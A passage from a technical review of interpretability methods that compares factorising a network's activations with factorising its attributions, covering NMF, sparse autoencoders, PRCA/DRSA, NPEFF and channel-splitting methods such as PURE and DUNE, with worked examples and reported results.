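|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | 2 and 0 | 2 and 1.5 |
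| (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0.75) | 2 and 0 | 0 and 2 |

The first solution keeps channel a in one factor and records the neighbour in another. The second assigns channel a to different factors at the two positions. Both have zero error, but a reader of the first solution would have to check whether the effect of one factor depends on the other. DINOv2's separate factors for left and right raise the same issue, because they identify where a patch is but not whether an ear detector has a different effect there.

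The trace of context must also be large enough to affect the factorisation. If attention had copied only a hundredth of n, the third channel would be 0.03 at position 2. Leaving it out would add only 0.0009 to the squared error, so a factorisation with few factors would gain almost nothing by recording it. A later layer could still multiply that small activation by a large weight.

Context within the vector also makes heat maps harder to interpret. In an image of a rabbit, an "Elsewhere" factor is active on the background but depends on the rabbit, so its heat map might wrongly suggest that the network relies on grass or sky to recognise the animal. Fel and colleagues found this dependence by masking parts of the image, which tests what a factor depends on as well as where it is active.

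### Opposite roles can cancel in a total

Attributions can reveal a difference that the activations do not contain, but totalling the attributions by position or by channel may hide it, just as totalling activations hides differences between them. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes both kinds of total as extremely lossy.

In the example where the role reverses, the attribution of a is 2 at position 1 and −2 at position 2, so the channel's total is zero, the same as for a channel the network never uses. Setting a to zero at both positions doesn't reveal the difference either, because the score is 2 + 1 = 3 before the change and 0 + 3 = 3 after it. Setting a to zero at one position at a time reveals both effects, since the score falls by 2 for position 1 and rises by 2 for position 2.

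Adding the positive and negative attributions separately would give 2 and −2, which would show that the channel has opposing effects. A map of the attributions would also show where those effects occur.

However, a channel can have attributions of opposite signs without having two roles. In one CoinRun frame, a factor that detected saws had a positive attribution at one position and a negative attribution at the next, both measured for the network's estimate of whether the player would succeed. The researchers suspected that correlations in the game were responsible. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level. If the estimate should rise by two percentage points there, the network could add one point for each, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall. Both methods give the same estimate on ordinary levels, but the second gives the wall a negative attribution.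 Showing the network a wall without a coin would distinguish between them.

### Large activations and influential ones

Minimising squared error favours large activations, whatever their effect on the output. Suppose only one factor is available to describe two patterns that never occur together. The first pattern gives one channel an activation of 10 with a gradient of zero, and the second gives a different channel an activation of 1 with a gradient of 3, so all of the attribution belongs to the second. Leaving out the first pattern adds 100 to the squared error each time it occurs, while leaving out the second adds 1. The factor will therefore describe the first pattern unless the second occurs more than 100 times as often.

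Activation and influence are only loosely related in real networks. Oikarinen and Weng set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured the effect on every image, combining the changes in accuracy and prediction error. They then ranked the images by how strongly they activated each channel.

| Images with the strongest activation | Average share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
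| Top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

An image in the top 0.2% had about seven times the average effect, so strong activations mattered more than weak ones. But more than two-thirds of a channel's effect came from images outside the top 10%. The relationship was weaker in early layers. In the first layer, the top 10% of images accounted for 12% of the effect, compared with 39% in the last group of layers. Oikarinen and Weng tested channels rather than factors. They averaged each channel's activation over the whole image, so their results do not show how influence varies between positions.

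Which activations matter also depends on which output one wants to explain. Fel and colleagues trained linear models on DINOv2's activations for different tasks, then ranked the SAE factors by their average coefficient and by how closely their direction matched the weights for each task. Classification used a wide range of factors. The top 50 factors for segmentation, which divides a picture into labelled regions, all followed object boundaries. Depth estimation relied on factors for perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture. The activation matrix is the same for all three tasks, so a factorisation that minimises only reconstruction error cannot favour the factors that matter for one of them.

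## Factorising attributions instead of activations

A difference in a channel's output role may show up only in its gradients or attributions, so one way to separate such roles is to factorise a table of gradients or attributions instead of A.

### Choosing what to factorise

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* recommends choosing activations, gradients or attributions to suit the question. Suppose a layer has an ear channel and a grass channel, and the output is the score for "dog". Each pair of numbers below gives the ear channel first.

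| Position | Activations | Gradients | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 5) | (0.5, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (4, 5) | (−0.5, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 5) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |

The activations are the same at positions 1 and 2, and grass makes up 75 of their 107 units of squared size, so a factorisation with few factors will mostly describe grass. The gradients are largest at position 3, where the network has not detected an ear but detecting one would raise the score most. The attributions leave out the grass and have opposite signs at positions 1 and 2.

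The article also suggests balancing the three choices, and some later methods do. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) filters and scores the activations by attribution before applying NMF to up to 60 images at once. *FACE* (2025) still factorises activations, but modifies NMF so that the factors also preserve the classifier's predictions. *Conceptualizing Uncertainty* (Roberts et al., 2025) follows CRAFT in factorising the activations first and measuring each factor's importance afterwards. This can rank the factors, but it cannot split a factor whose effect differs between positions.

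### Splitting a channel by the later groups it affects

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also used attribution to connect the neuron groups of different layers. Groups fitted to each layer separately need not have any simple relationship. The article calls two factorisations "compatible" if the earlier layer's groups combine naturally into the later layer's groups, and it obtains them as follows:

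1. Factorise the later layer into N groups.
2. Calculate the attribution of every cell in the earlier layer to each of the N groups.
3. Replace each cell with N copies and divide its activation among them in proportion to the absolute values of the attributions.
4. Factorise this wider table.
5. In each factor, add the weights of a channel's N copies to get one weight for the original channel.

With 500 channels and six later groups, the wider table has 3,000 columns. The table below shows one channel whose activation is 4 at two positions.

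| Position | Activation | Attribution to group 1 | Attribution to group 2 | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |

At position 1, the absolute attributions add up to 4, so the copies receive three quarters and one quarter of the activation. At position 2, only group 2 has any attribution, so its copy receives the whole activation.

One factor can reproduce the original column, (4, 4), but no single factor can reproduce both (3, 1) and (0, 4). Two factors can, with (3, 1) active only at position 1 and (0, 4) active only at position 2. After the merge, both factors give the original channel a weight of 4, but in H they are still active at different positions. The earlier proof that identical rows have identical coefficients does not apply here, because it requires independent factors and these two become the same pattern once merged.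 The difference between their coefficients comes from the attributions.

The merge is safe because a cell's copies always add up to its activation. If the factorisation reproduces the wider table exactly, merging the copies reproduces the original exactly. Otherwise, the errors in a cell's copies add together, and the squared error in the original table is at most N times that in the wider one.

The article mentions as a drawback that the method tends to create separate factors when the same channel has different attributions in different places. This is a problem for someone who wants six groups to summarise a layer, since every split uses up a factor that could have described something else. Even differences of degree cause splits. A channel with attributions of (3, 1) at one position and (2, 2) at another also needs two factors, although it supports both groups at both positions. However,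 someone who wants to know whether a channel has several output roles needs these splits.

The split discards the sign and size of the attributions. Because it uses absolute values, attributions of (0, 2) and (0, −2) both give (0, 4), and a channel that supports a group in one place and opposes it in another stays in one factor. Giving each group separate copies for positive and negative attributions would fix this but make the table twice as wide. Because the split is proportional, attributions of (3, 1) and (0.03, 0.01) give the same copies. If all of a cell's attributions are zero, the proportions are undefined and the user has to choose a rule, such as an equal split. The article does not test whether the resulting factors match real differences in role, and it says later work may well replace the formula.

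### Integrated gradients for a hidden layer

The researchers who trained the CoinRun network factorised attributions instead of activations. They explained the network's value function, which estimates the probability that the player will complete the level, counting later successes slightly less.

Activation times gradient uses the gradient only at the current activations. The CoinRun researchers used integrated gradients instead, which averages the gradient while the whole layer rises from zero to its actual state:

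attribution of cell i = aᵢ × the average of ∂F/∂aᵢ at αa, as α runs from 0 to 1

The attributions add up to F(a) − F(0), where a is the list of the layer's activations and F is the output as a function of them. This is the difference between the actual output and the output with every activation in the layer set to zero.

Averaging the gradient between 0 and the activation corrects the attribution in the earlier example, where the output stops rising once an activation reaches 1 and activation times gradient gives zero at an activation of 4. The gradient is 1 for the first quarter of the way from 0 to 4 and 0 for the rest, so its average is 0.25. The attribution is then 4 × 0.25 = 1, which equals the effect of removing the activation. The CoinRun researchers approximated the average from ten evenly spaced values of α, from 0.1 to 1. Only two of those points fall where the output is rising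 in this example, so the approximation would give 0.8.

### Attribution-based NMF in CoinRun

The researchers calculated attributions for a few thousand frames and put them in a table with one row per position in each frame. Since NMF requires non-negative entries, they made one table of the positive attributions and another of the absolute values of the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. They then stacked one table below the other, noting that placing them side by side would also have worked.

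The two arrangements treat a channel with opposite roles differently. Suppose its attributions at two positions are 2 and −2. Stacking the positive and negative parts gives a single column, (2, 0, 0, 2), which one factor can reproduce. Placing them side by side gives the rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), which need two factors. The stacked version therefore preserves the sign in H rather than W. The channel stays in one factor, which has one heat map for evidence of success and another for evidence of failure.

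Factorising the attributions into four factors picked out saws, coins, enemies moving left, and the player or enemies moving right. The researchers compared these with the first four of 16 factors from the activations, which responded to short walls, the velocity squares or the left edge of the screen, long walls, and the left ends of platforms. They concluded that factorising attributions usually picks out more salient features when there are few factors, because attribution reflects whether a response matters as well as what caused it.

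That conclusion rests on handwritten labels, and the remaining activation-based factors included ones for coins, saws and characters moving right. Activation-based NMF could therefore find most of the same objects, but it needed more factors. Whether NMF was applied to activations or attributions, the factors were usually close to single channels. Attribution-based NMF mostly selected the channels that mattered, and the comparison includes no example of one channel divided between two roles.

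The attributions were also concentrated in a few places. In one frame, ten combinations of position and factor accounted for more than 80% of the total absolute attribution. This made errors fairly easy to trace. The estimated chance of success once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame, and the heat maps pointed to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, which the network had misidentified as a coin.

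The share of interpretable factors depended on how many different levels the network had trained on. Two researchers judged eight factors from each of several networks, without being told how many levels each had trained on. On average, they judged 20% of the factors interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels and 84% in networks trained on 100,000. The judgements were subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher put the share at 52.5% and the other at 8.75%. All the main results come from the third of five convolutional layers, because the other layers were much harder to interpret.

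### Testing the factors by editing the network

The researchers then removed two factors from the network and watched how it played. For a factor v, they multiplied the weights that read from the layer by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

where I is the identity matrix. This removes the part of each activation vector that lies along v and leaves everything at right angles to it. If v contained only the first channel, the edit would simply disconnect that channel from the next layer, and the real factors were close to this case. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each network failed, according to what the player hit.

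| Network | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Saw factor removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy factor removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Each edit raised the targeted kind of failure about thirtyfold. The edit for left-moving enemies also raised failures on right-moving ones from 0.12% to 0.97%. Enemies can change direction, so some of the right-moving ones may have been moving left when the player needed to avoid them.

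Neither the original edit nor repeated attempts completely removed the network's ability to detect saws. When the researchers made the saws invisible, the unedited network hit one on 32.20% of levels, so the edit produced only about 39% of the possible increase in that rate. Repeating the procedure raised this share to around 50% at most before other abilities suffered. The network must have had other ways of detecting saws that the factor did not capture.

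The edits are good evidence that the factors influence play in the way their attributions suggest. They are weaker evidence for choosing to factorise attributions over activations, because the researchers did not try the same edits with activation-based factors. Each edit also removes its factor at every position, so it cannot show whether the factor had one role or several.

### Directions chosen for their relevance

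Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, adapted PCA and ICA to attribution, which they call relevance. Each position supplies its activation vector, a, and a second vector, c, that describes how the output responds. For an active channel, the entry in c is the channel's attribution divided by its activation. For an inactive channel it is zero. A direction u of length 1 then has the relevance

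R = (u · a)(u · c)

which is high when the activations extend along u and the output rises along u. If a set of perpendicular directions covers the whole layer, their relevances add up to the layer's total attribution.

Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) finds the directions with the highest average relevance. The closed-form solution is the leading eigenvectors of the average of acᵀ + caᵀ. Replacing c with a turns this into PCA without centring.

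PCA and PRCA have different leading components in the earlier example of a large but useless activation. Two patterns occur equally often, one with a = (10, 0) and c = (0, 0), and the other with a = (0, 1) and c = (0, 3). PCA uses the average of aaᵀ, which has 50 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its leading component is the first channel. For PRCA the diagonal entries are 0 and 3, so its leading component is the second channel, which produces all of the attribution.

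PRCA can still give a misleading direction when the two channels are active together. With a = (10, 1) and c = (0, 3), the total attribution is 3, but the leading direction, (0.67, 0.74), has a relevance of 16.6. The perpendicular direction has a relevance of −13.6, which cancels most of it. Much of a direction's relevance can therefore come from a large activation that has no effect by itself.

To test PRCA, Chormai and colleagues removed patches from images, from most to least relevant, and measured how fast the class score fell. They used the area under each curve as the score, so a lower score means that the explanation ranked the important patches higher. On a VGG-16 network, one PRCA direction scored 5.36, compared with 7.92 for one PCA direction and 7.67 for the single most relevant channel. PRCA scored lowest of these methods in all six combinations of network and attribution method,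 but its lead on a ResNet-18 network was small (3.80 against 3.89, with an error of up to 0.42).

The single PRCA direction also beat the score of 5.97 from an explanation that used the whole VGG-16 layer. Chormai and colleagues suggest that the direction leaves out inhibitory signals that hide weaker evidence. That would help find supporting patches, but it also means the direction omits part of what determined the network's score.

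Their second method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), divides the layer into several perpendicular subspaces, each of which may have many dimensions. For each subspace, it sets negative relevances to zero and calculates the root mean square of the rest over the data:

sₖ = √(average over positions of Rₖ²)

It then chooses the subspaces to maximise (average over k of √sₖ)². The root mean square is higher for subspaces that are very relevant to some inputs than for those slightly relevant to all. Relevances of 4 and 0 give 2.83, while 2 and 2 give 2. Across subspaces, the total score is higher when the sₖ values are similar. Values of 4 and 0 give a score of 1, while 2 and 2 give 2. The method therefore favours several specialised subspaces over one that takes all the relevance. The maximisation has no closed-form solution, so the method starts from random subspaces and improves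 them gradually.

Chormai and colleagues also ran a version they call DSA, which replaces c with a and changes nothing else, so it gives the most direct comparison between activations and attributions as the target. The patch-removal scores below are for four subspaces, and lower is better. LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) and Shapley values are two attribution methods.

| Network and attribution method | From activations (DSA) | From attributions (DRSA) | Largest error |
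|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, first version, LRP | 3.20 | 2.81 | 0.20 |
| VGG-16, second version, LRP | 2.80 | 2.53 | 0.16 |
| NFNet-F0, LRP | 1.96 | 1.96 | 0.08 |
| VGG-16, first version, Shapley | 2.76 | 2.52 | 0.25 |
| VGG-16, second version, Shapley | 2.64 | 2.45 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-18, LRP | 2.40 | 2.16 | 0.40 |

Factorising attributions did better than factorising activations in five cases and tied in the sixth, NFNet-F0, the most recent of these networks. The improvement was modest and exceeded the largest error only in the first two rows.

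DRSA also isolated a known fault in VGG-16, which partly relied on Chinese-character watermarks to recognise cartons. One of the four subspaces for "carton" responded to the watermark. When Chormai and colleagues added watermarks to a quarter of the pictures that did not show cartons, accuracy on a group of easily confused classes fell from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting that subspace's unusually high relevance from the carton score recovered 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the network's last layer on watermarked pictures recovered 4.8 points, but someone had to know about the watermark and make the pictures.

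These methods partly solve the problem of a channel with several roles. Positions with identical activations still have identical projections onto every subspace, but their relevances can differ because c can differ. The role therefore appears in the relevance, not in the choice of direction.

### Sparse autoencoders with gradient information

SAEs usually learn from activations alone. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of research notes from the AI company's interpretability team, argues that a feature is a "representation" when viewed from the input and an "action" when viewed from the output, and that both should be sparse. The notes propose a loss with two extra terms:

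loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ hᵢ + α Σ |hᵢ(wᵢ · g)| + β |(x − x̂) · g|

Here g is the gradient of the language model's prediction error with respect to x, and wᵢ is factor i. The term with α penalises the total attribution of the factors, which encourages the SAE to explain each prediction with a few of them. The term with β penalises reconstruction errors that would affect the prediction. If g is (5, 0), an error of (0, 1) adds nothing to this penalty, while an equally large error of (1, 0) adds 5β. In a brief trial on a one-layer transformer, the factors looked about as good as ordinary ones. Anthropic considered the result inconclusive.

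In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) disturbed the activations of language models and found that the size of a disturbance was only weakly correlated with its effect on the prediction error. The effects of disturbances in different directions could differ by a factor of up to 1,000. An estimate from the gradient predicted the effect better than size did, especially in later layers and for small disturbances.

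Their gradient SAE keeps the usual reconstruction loss and changes only the rule for choosing which factors are active. An ordinary SAE with a fixed limit keeps the factors with the highest readings, zᵢ. The gradient SAE keeps those with the highest values of

zᵢ + β zᵢ |wᵢ · g|

and uses the original readings as their coefficients. Olmo and colleagues set β to 100,000 because the slopes wᵢ · g are tiny. With a typical slope of 0.00002, a reading of 2 scores 2 + 4 = 6, which beats a reading of 5 with a slope of zero. Factors that rarely affect the prediction are seldom chosen and so receive little training.

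In GPT-2 Small, the gradient SAE reconstructed activations about as accurately as an ordinary one and disturbed the model's predictions slightly less. With 32 active factors per token, 34% of the gradient SAE's factors were inactive throughout a test, compared with 43% for the ordinary SAE. The largest difference was in steering, where adding a gradient SAE factor to the activations raised the probability of its associated words more than five times as much, on average, as adding an ordinary SAE factor, with smaller effects on other words. Most of this gain came from having fewer factors with no effect, since the strongest factors of the two SAEs were similar. Three people who rated a sample of factors without knowing their source found the two kinds about equally interpretable.

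These tests covered only models in the GPT-2 family, and Olmo and colleagues did not establish whether stronger effects on single tokens carry over to more abstract behaviour. Later work uses the same kind of score in other ways. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains an SAE in cycles. After each cycle, it keeps the encoder weights of the factors that repeatedly have large attributions and reinitialises the rest. *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also uses gradients to identify influential factors.

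The gradient SAE can choose different factors for identical vectors, such as those for "bat" in "The bat flew away" and "The bat was made of ash", because the prediction error, and therefore the gradient, depends on which word comes next. This makes the factors harder to interpret, because the choice depends on text that the model had not yet received when it computed the vector. A factor's presence therefore no longer reflects only what the model represented at that token.

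### Factorising sensitivity to the weights

Gradients with respect to a network's weights, rather than its activations, lead to another table. Matena and Raffel, in *NPEFF*, measured how sensitive a classifier's prediction for each input is to each weight. For input x and weight θⱼ, the entry is

F(x, j) = Σ over classes y of p(y) × (∂ log p(y) / ∂θⱼ)²

where p(y) is the probability the network gives to class y. Suppose there are two classes with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a small increase in the weight changes their log-probabilities at rates of 0.2 and −0.8. The entry is then 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. These numbers form the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which predicts how far a small change in the weights will shift the network's probabilities.

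Squares cannot be negative, so NMF applies directly. Each row of the table is an input, each column is a weight, and each factor is a set of weights that matter for the same inputs. Matena and Raffel scaled the data for each input to the same size, because otherwise a few unusual inputs dominated. They also developed a version that keeps the interactions between weights, which the diagonal leaves out.

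Some factors were easy to recognise from the inputs with the highest coefficients. In a model that detects duplicate questions, one factor covered pairs with the same question about different places, such as the best eye hospital in Kolkata and in Pune. In an image classifier, one factor covered striped animals of many species.

To check that the factors reflected the network's processing, Matena and Raffel shifted the weights slightly along a factor and measured the ratio of the change in predictions for its top 128 inputs to the change for random inputs. In a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the median ratio was 7.64 for the version with interactions and 5.26 for the diagonal version. In the image classifier, it was 2.45 for the version with interactions and 4.81 for the diagonal version. The top inputs were somewhat more sensitive to any change in the weights,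 but not by enough to explain these ratios.

Another test applied the method to a transformer compiled from a known program, so the factors could be checked against that program. With 32 factors, 30 had top inputs that all shared a concept from the program, and with 128 factors, 92 did. An attempt to repair a model was less successful. Shifting the weights along a factor that seemed to represent a faulty rule raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point for only four of the 48 such factors.

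NPEFF avoids choosing one class by averaging over all the classes to which the network assigns high probability. However, it is poorly suited to separating a channel's roles at different positions. A convolutional network uses the same weights at every position, so a weight's gradient is a sum over positions. Contributions of 2 at one position and −2 at another cancel before NPEFF squares the gradient.

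### How far the attributions can be trusted

A factorisation of attributions inherits every weakness of the attribution method. If the output is the product of two activations, 2 and 3, activation times gradient gives each an attribution of 6, so the attributions sum to twice the output. Integrated gradients along a straight line from zero gives each 3. If the path instead raises the first activation to 2 before raising the second, the first receives 0 and the second receives 6. Attributions also depend on where the path starts. In the example with the flat output, a path that starts at 2 instead of 0 never crosses the rising part, and the attribution falls from 1 to 0.

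*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* raises the possibility that this dependence on the path dominates the results. It describes attribution between adjacent layers as reliable because the calculation is almost linear. It also reports that attribution from high-level features to the output was much more consistent than attribution from pixels. This favours the compatible factorisation when the two layers are close together.

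Correlated channels cause a different difficulty. If two channels' activations, a and b, are always equal, networks that output a, b and 3a − 2b agree on all the data. But when both activations are 2, the first channel's attributions in these networks are 2, 0 and 6 respectively. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* proves more generally that when an intervention moves activations in a direction in which the data do not vary, the same observations are consistent with any attribution. A researcher with access to the weights can calculate the correct attribution, but it describes how the network would respond to combinations of activations that never occur. This may explain the unexpected signs in CoinRun.

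The CoinRun attributions were least orderly when something unusual happened. In one frame, the network mistook the crouching player for a saw, and its estimate of success fell from 94% to 85%. Most factors then had both substantial positive and substantial negative attributions, and the factors missed a significant part of the attribution. The researchers suggest that rare frames have little influence on the factors because NMF weights every frame equally. The factors may therefore be least complete for the errors people most want to explain.

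People can also manipulate attributions. Chormai and colleagues used an existing technique to alter images imperceptibly, so that the heat map resembled that of an unrelated picture while the output barely changed. For one breed of dog, the part of the heat map from the first PRCA direction stayed closer to the original heat map than to the unrelated picture's. Factorisation may therefore make some explanations more robust, but the test covered only one class in one network.

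### The choice of output

Every table of attributions is specific to a particular output. The CoinRun factors explain the estimate of success, while a separate output determines the player's moves. A channel that affected only the moves would have no attribution in this table, so it could not appear in any factor.

Analysing attributions for several outputs together can reveal features those outputs share. Chormai and colleagues applied DRSA to pictures of six kinds of butterfly, explaining the output for each picture's own class. One subspace, for white dots, supported both "monarch" and "admiral", while another, for an orange and black texture, supported only "monarch".

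The choice of inputs also affects which roles a factorisation can find. *What is Missing?* (2026) points out that a network may recognise a class partly by the absence of something. If stripes count against "horse", the stripe channel will be at zero in most pictures of horses, and so will its attribution. Factorising the attributions from those pictures would therefore miss the channel's role. The paper instead calculates attributions for "horse" on pictures of other animals, where the stripes are present and their attribution is negative. A negative value alone doesn't prove that stripes count against "horse", since attributions can be noisy.

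*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) separates the two roles by changing where the attribution starts. The network takes DNA sequences as input and makes predictions for different cell types. Attribution from the prediction for one cell type shows which parts of the sequence affect that prediction through a given channel. Attribution from the channel's own activation shows what the channel detects, without any influence from later layers.

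## Splitting a channel by the inputs that drive it

Several methods divide a polysemantic channel into parts by attributing its activation to units in earlier layers. They analyse one channel at a time, so unlike NMF they do not find patterns that several channels share.

### The assumption of separate circuits

These methods assume that if one channel responds to two unrelated things, different earlier units drive it in each case. For example, a channel that responds to both fur and polished metal might be driven by hair and snout detectors when the picture shows a dog, and by a detector of bright glints when it shows a car. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) states this as a hypothesis, suggesting that a channel becomes polysemantic when several circuits (parts of the network that each perform one task) pass through it. *Interpretability Without Tradeoffs* (Bağcı, Schiele and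 colleagues, 2026) relies on the same assumption and cites earlier work for it. Both papers consider only units one layer back.

One layer back, the calculation is simple. Before the nonlinear function, a channel's value (its pre-activation) is

z = W₁q₁ + W₂q₂ + … + b

where q lists the activations in the layer below, W lists the channel's incoming weights, and b is a constant. Unit j contributes Wⱼqⱼ. The full list of contributions, written W∘q, adds up to z − b, so this attribution involves no approximation. Two positions can have the same z but quite different lists.

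### PURE and virtual neurons

PURE was an early method of this kind. For each channel in the second-to-last layer of several ResNet image classifiers, Dreyer and colleagues collected the 100 images that activated it most. They then multiplied the activation of each unit in the layer below by its gradient. When a single linear step separates the two layers and the channel is active, the gradient is the incoming weight, so the result is W∘q.

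PURE groups the 100 attribution vectors with k-means, usually with k = 2, and treats each group as a "virtual neuron". For a new image, it calculates the attributions again and assigns the response to the group with the nearest centre. The network does not change, so a virtual neuron is only a label for a response and cannot be edited as a unit.

One channel in ResNet-50 separated into lipstick and boars. Another separated into two more closely related groups, white spots on dark round objects and white spots on birds' wings. But k-means returns two groups even when a channel has only one role, so getting two groups is not evidence that a channel is polysemantic. Dreyer and colleagues also applied it to channels that seemed to detect only lines or only coral.

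To test the groups, they cropped each image to the part that mattered to the channel and compared the crops using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. In ResNet-101, groups based on attributions were more compact and better separated than groups based on the layer's activations. The attribution-based groups came close to groups based on DINOv2's vectors for the crops.

The activations did worse partly because they describe everything in the picture. One channel responded to vegetation on the horizon, and the activation vectors for two pictures of this could be far apart because one also contained a boat. The attributions leave out the boat if it contributes nothing to the channel. These results depend on how CLIP measures similarity, and Dreyer and colleagues recommend testing with people or in controlled settings.

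### Neuron embeddings in a language model

Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, used the same product of inputs and weights for the MLP channels of GPT-2 Small, and called it a neuron embedding. He ran 10,000 texts through the model and, for each channel, kept the first examples that reached at least 75% of the channel's maximum, up to a limit of 100. This gives a more varied sample than keeping the 100 strongest. He then merged similar examples into groups until the groups were too far apart to merge, so he did not have to choose the number of groups in advance.

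The examples for one channel formed six groups, two of which concerned numbers of events. Another channel had two behaviours, one almost 50 times as common as the other. A reader who looked at 20 of its examples at random would miss the rarer behaviour about two-thirds of the time.

Multiplying the incoming vectors by the weights before clustering produced tighter groups than clustering the vectors alone. The typical distance within a group fell from 0.31 to 0.21, and the distance between groups rose from 0.63 to 0.73. However, Foote measured each method's distances in the space used for that method's clustering, so these changes are only weak evidence that the groups are more meaningful.

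He also added a penalty to SAE training to discourage each factor from responding to dissimilar neuron embeddings. On a small network that recognises handwritten digits, this left fewer factors permanently inactive. But replacing the network's activations with the SAE's reconstruction reduced accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 without the penalty.

### From labels to editable units

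PURE and neuron embeddings sort examples but do not produce new units. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse and colleagues, 2025) instead rearranges a channel's weights to make separate units that together do the same job as the original channel. According to Bağcı and colleagues, this method needs labelled examples of the concepts and leaves an extra unit with no clear interpretation. Hesse and colleagues demonstrated it only on convolutional networks.

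DUNE, the method of Bağcı and colleagues, needs no labels. (An earlier version of the paper calls it ELUDe.) It works as follows:

1. Collect the positions where the channel responds most strongly. Each image position or token counts separately.
2. Calculate W∘q at each position and scale it to length 1, so that the clustering depends on which units contributed rather than how strongly.
3. Cluster these vectors and average each cluster to obtain a representative, also of length 1. Vectors that clearly belong to the cluster count for more in the average.
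4. Create one subunit per cluster and divide the channel's incoming weights among the subunits.
5. Add the subunits' outputs to recover the original pre-activation.

DUNE clusters the points with HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups and leaves scattered points unassigned. HDBSCAN determines the number of clusters from the data, and DUNE does not split a channel that has only one cluster.

The number of subunits still depends on the user's settings, including the smallest cluster allowed. In the last layer of DINOv2, 60,000 examples per channel gave an average of about four subunits, and 400,000 examples gave about eight. Lowering the minimum cluster size from 1,000 to 750 then raised the average to more than 11. The number of subunits is therefore not a reliable count of a channel's roles.

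### The rule for dividing the weights

For each unit in the layer below, DUNE compares the absolute values of that unit's entries in the cluster representatives. A set S of subunits takes the unit's weight if

ρ × (the smallest entry in S) > (the largest entry outside S)

where the margin ρ is between 0 and 1. The subunits in S then share the weight equally, and the others get none of it. If no set has a clear lead, all the subunits share the weight equally. A smaller ρ requires a larger lead. DUNE tries 20 values of ρ for each channel and keeps the one for which the subunits respond most strongly to their own clusters compared with the others.

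Suppose a channel has a bias of b = −0.8 and four incoming weights, from detectors for hair, snouts, glints and edges in the layer below. The clustering has produced one cluster for dogs and one for cars. For simplicity, all examples in a cluster are identical.

| | Hair | Snout | Glint | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming weight | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Activations for a dog | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Activations for a car | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
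| Contributions for a dog | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Contributions for a car | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Dog representative | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Car representative | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| Dog subunit's weights | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Car subunit's weights | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |

With ρ = 0.5, the dog subunit takes the weights for hair and snout, and the car subunit takes the weight for glint. For the edge detector, 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.11 is less than 0.16, so the subunits share its weight. With ρ = 0.9, the product would be about 0.20, which is more than 0.16, so the dog subunit would take all of the edge detector's weight.

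DUNE divides b according to the average fraction of each weight that a subunit receives. The dog subunit has all of two weights, none of the third and half of the fourth, an average of 0.625, so its constant is −0.5. The car subunit's constant is −0.3. The outputs are then:

| Input | Dog subunit | Car subunit | Original channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 6.0 | 0.2 | 6.2 |
| Car | 0.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
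| Dog and car together | 6.0 | 6.2 | 12.2 |

The original channel has the same value for the dog and the car, but its subunits have different values for the two inputs. This would be true even if every other channel in the layer also had equal activations for both. The two inputs would then have identical rows in A, so no factorisation with independent factors could give them different coefficients.

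The subunits' weights add up to the original weights, so their outputs add up to the original value for every input, including inputs the clustering didn't use. The network's predictions therefore stay the same, apart from rounding error.

### Comparison with factorisation methods

Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with PCA, semi-NMF and several kinds of SAE on two vision transformers, using each method to split the values that an MLP adds to the residual stream. The table gives results for ViT-B/16, where every method except PCA used about eight times as many units as the original layer.

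The similarity score measures how alike the layer's own vectors are at the points of strongest response in the 100 images that activate a unit most. SIM@1 tests how well a concept predicts a unit's activations, including weaker ones. The last two columns give the share of the layer's variance that each method reproduces and the network's accuracy when it uses the reconstruction.

| Method | Similarity | SIM@1 | Variance reproduced | Accuracy |
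|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original channels | 36.4 | 11.3 | 100% | 85.1% |
| PCA | 35.6 | 12.2 | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| Semi-NMF | 41.9 | 14.6 | 66.9% | 84.9% |
| Standard SAE | 54.6 | 34.6 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 32.8 | 89.7% | 85.0% |
| Archetypal SAE | 59.2 | 45.1 | 79.8% | 84.9% |
| DUNE | 71.1 | 42.9 | 100% | 85.1% |

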